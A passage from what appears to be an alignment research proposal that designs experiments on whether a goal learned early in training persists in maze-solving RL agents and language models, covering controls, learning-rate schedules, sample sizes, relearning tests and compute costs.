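A decisive test could use mazes like Brown and Young's, where goals are easy to separate and networks are small. Red-first and cross-first agents would complete their different early phases, then train on red crosses for much longer. In Brown and Young's agents, shape influenced choices more than colour. Giving each group a different early goal would help control for this bias, because a general bias towards shape should lower both $q_{\text{red}}$ and $q_{\text{cross}}$ and mostly cancel out of $\Delta$.

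The two groups' later data also have to match, but agents that move differently see different parts of a maze, even under the same rules. So in half of the runs, both groups should learn from the same recorded episodes. If $\Delta$ is large only when agents collect their own data, the first goal probably lasts because it limits what they experience. If $\Delta$ is just as large with recorded data, the cause is more likely in the network.

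Researchers could test timing by inserting the differing phase after 0, 10 or 20 million steps of training on red crosses, and always following it with 30 million more such steps. Every agent would get the same amount of training after the phase, but agents with later phases would get more overall, so a second set of runs should keep the total length fixed. A fixed length exaggerates the effect of late phases, so a larger $\Delta$ after early phases would be especially convincing in these runs.

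The learning rate should stay constant in the main runs. Other runs could let it decay from the start, and half of these could reset it when the shared training begins. If the reset removes $\Delta$ and the agents remain equally skilled, the early goal probably persisted because the decayed learning rate made updates small.

Some runs should also include a few mazes in which the goals conflict and only one object earns a reward. The number of these mazes needed to make the two groups behave alike would measure how hard the early goal is to change.

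The experiment needs several random seeds, because testing one agent 100 times reveals little about how another would turn out. Suppose that the share of red rings chosen has a standard deviation of 0.2 between agents in the same group. An 80% chance of detecting a $\Delta$ of 0.2 at the 5% significance level would then require about 16 agents per group, and a $\Delta$ of 0.1 would require about 63. Researchers should also report each agent's result, since an average would hide the two clusters that Hebbar and Hubinger describe.

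The conflict tests should include blocked and longer routes as well as choices in open mazes. An agent that is steering towards an outcome should find another route when a wall blocks the usual one, and it may take a longer route to reach the object it prefers. The researchers should also check that both groups detect colours and shapes equally well.

Even if the two groups make the same choices, a trace of the early goal may remain. A relearning test, like the one that revealed savings in speech models, could detect it. After the shared training, one copy of each agent would earn rewards only for red objects and another only for crosses. If each group relearns its own first goal faster than the other group learns it, each has retained something of that goal. Agents that skipped the phase in which the groups differed would provide a baseline. Such a trace wouldn't meet the definition of a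 critical period for goals, but it would mean that the first goal could return more easily under further training.

The same design would take far more compute in language models. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 GPU hours, so two groups of 16 models would need 640,000 hours to test a single schedule. Most of the experiments would therefore have to use smaller models. Every model could train on the same two sets of documents, each favouring a different goal, in either order, and then on the same long stretch of neutral text. The tests would need tasks with many steps, in which the two goals require different actions and pursuing either one means giving something up.
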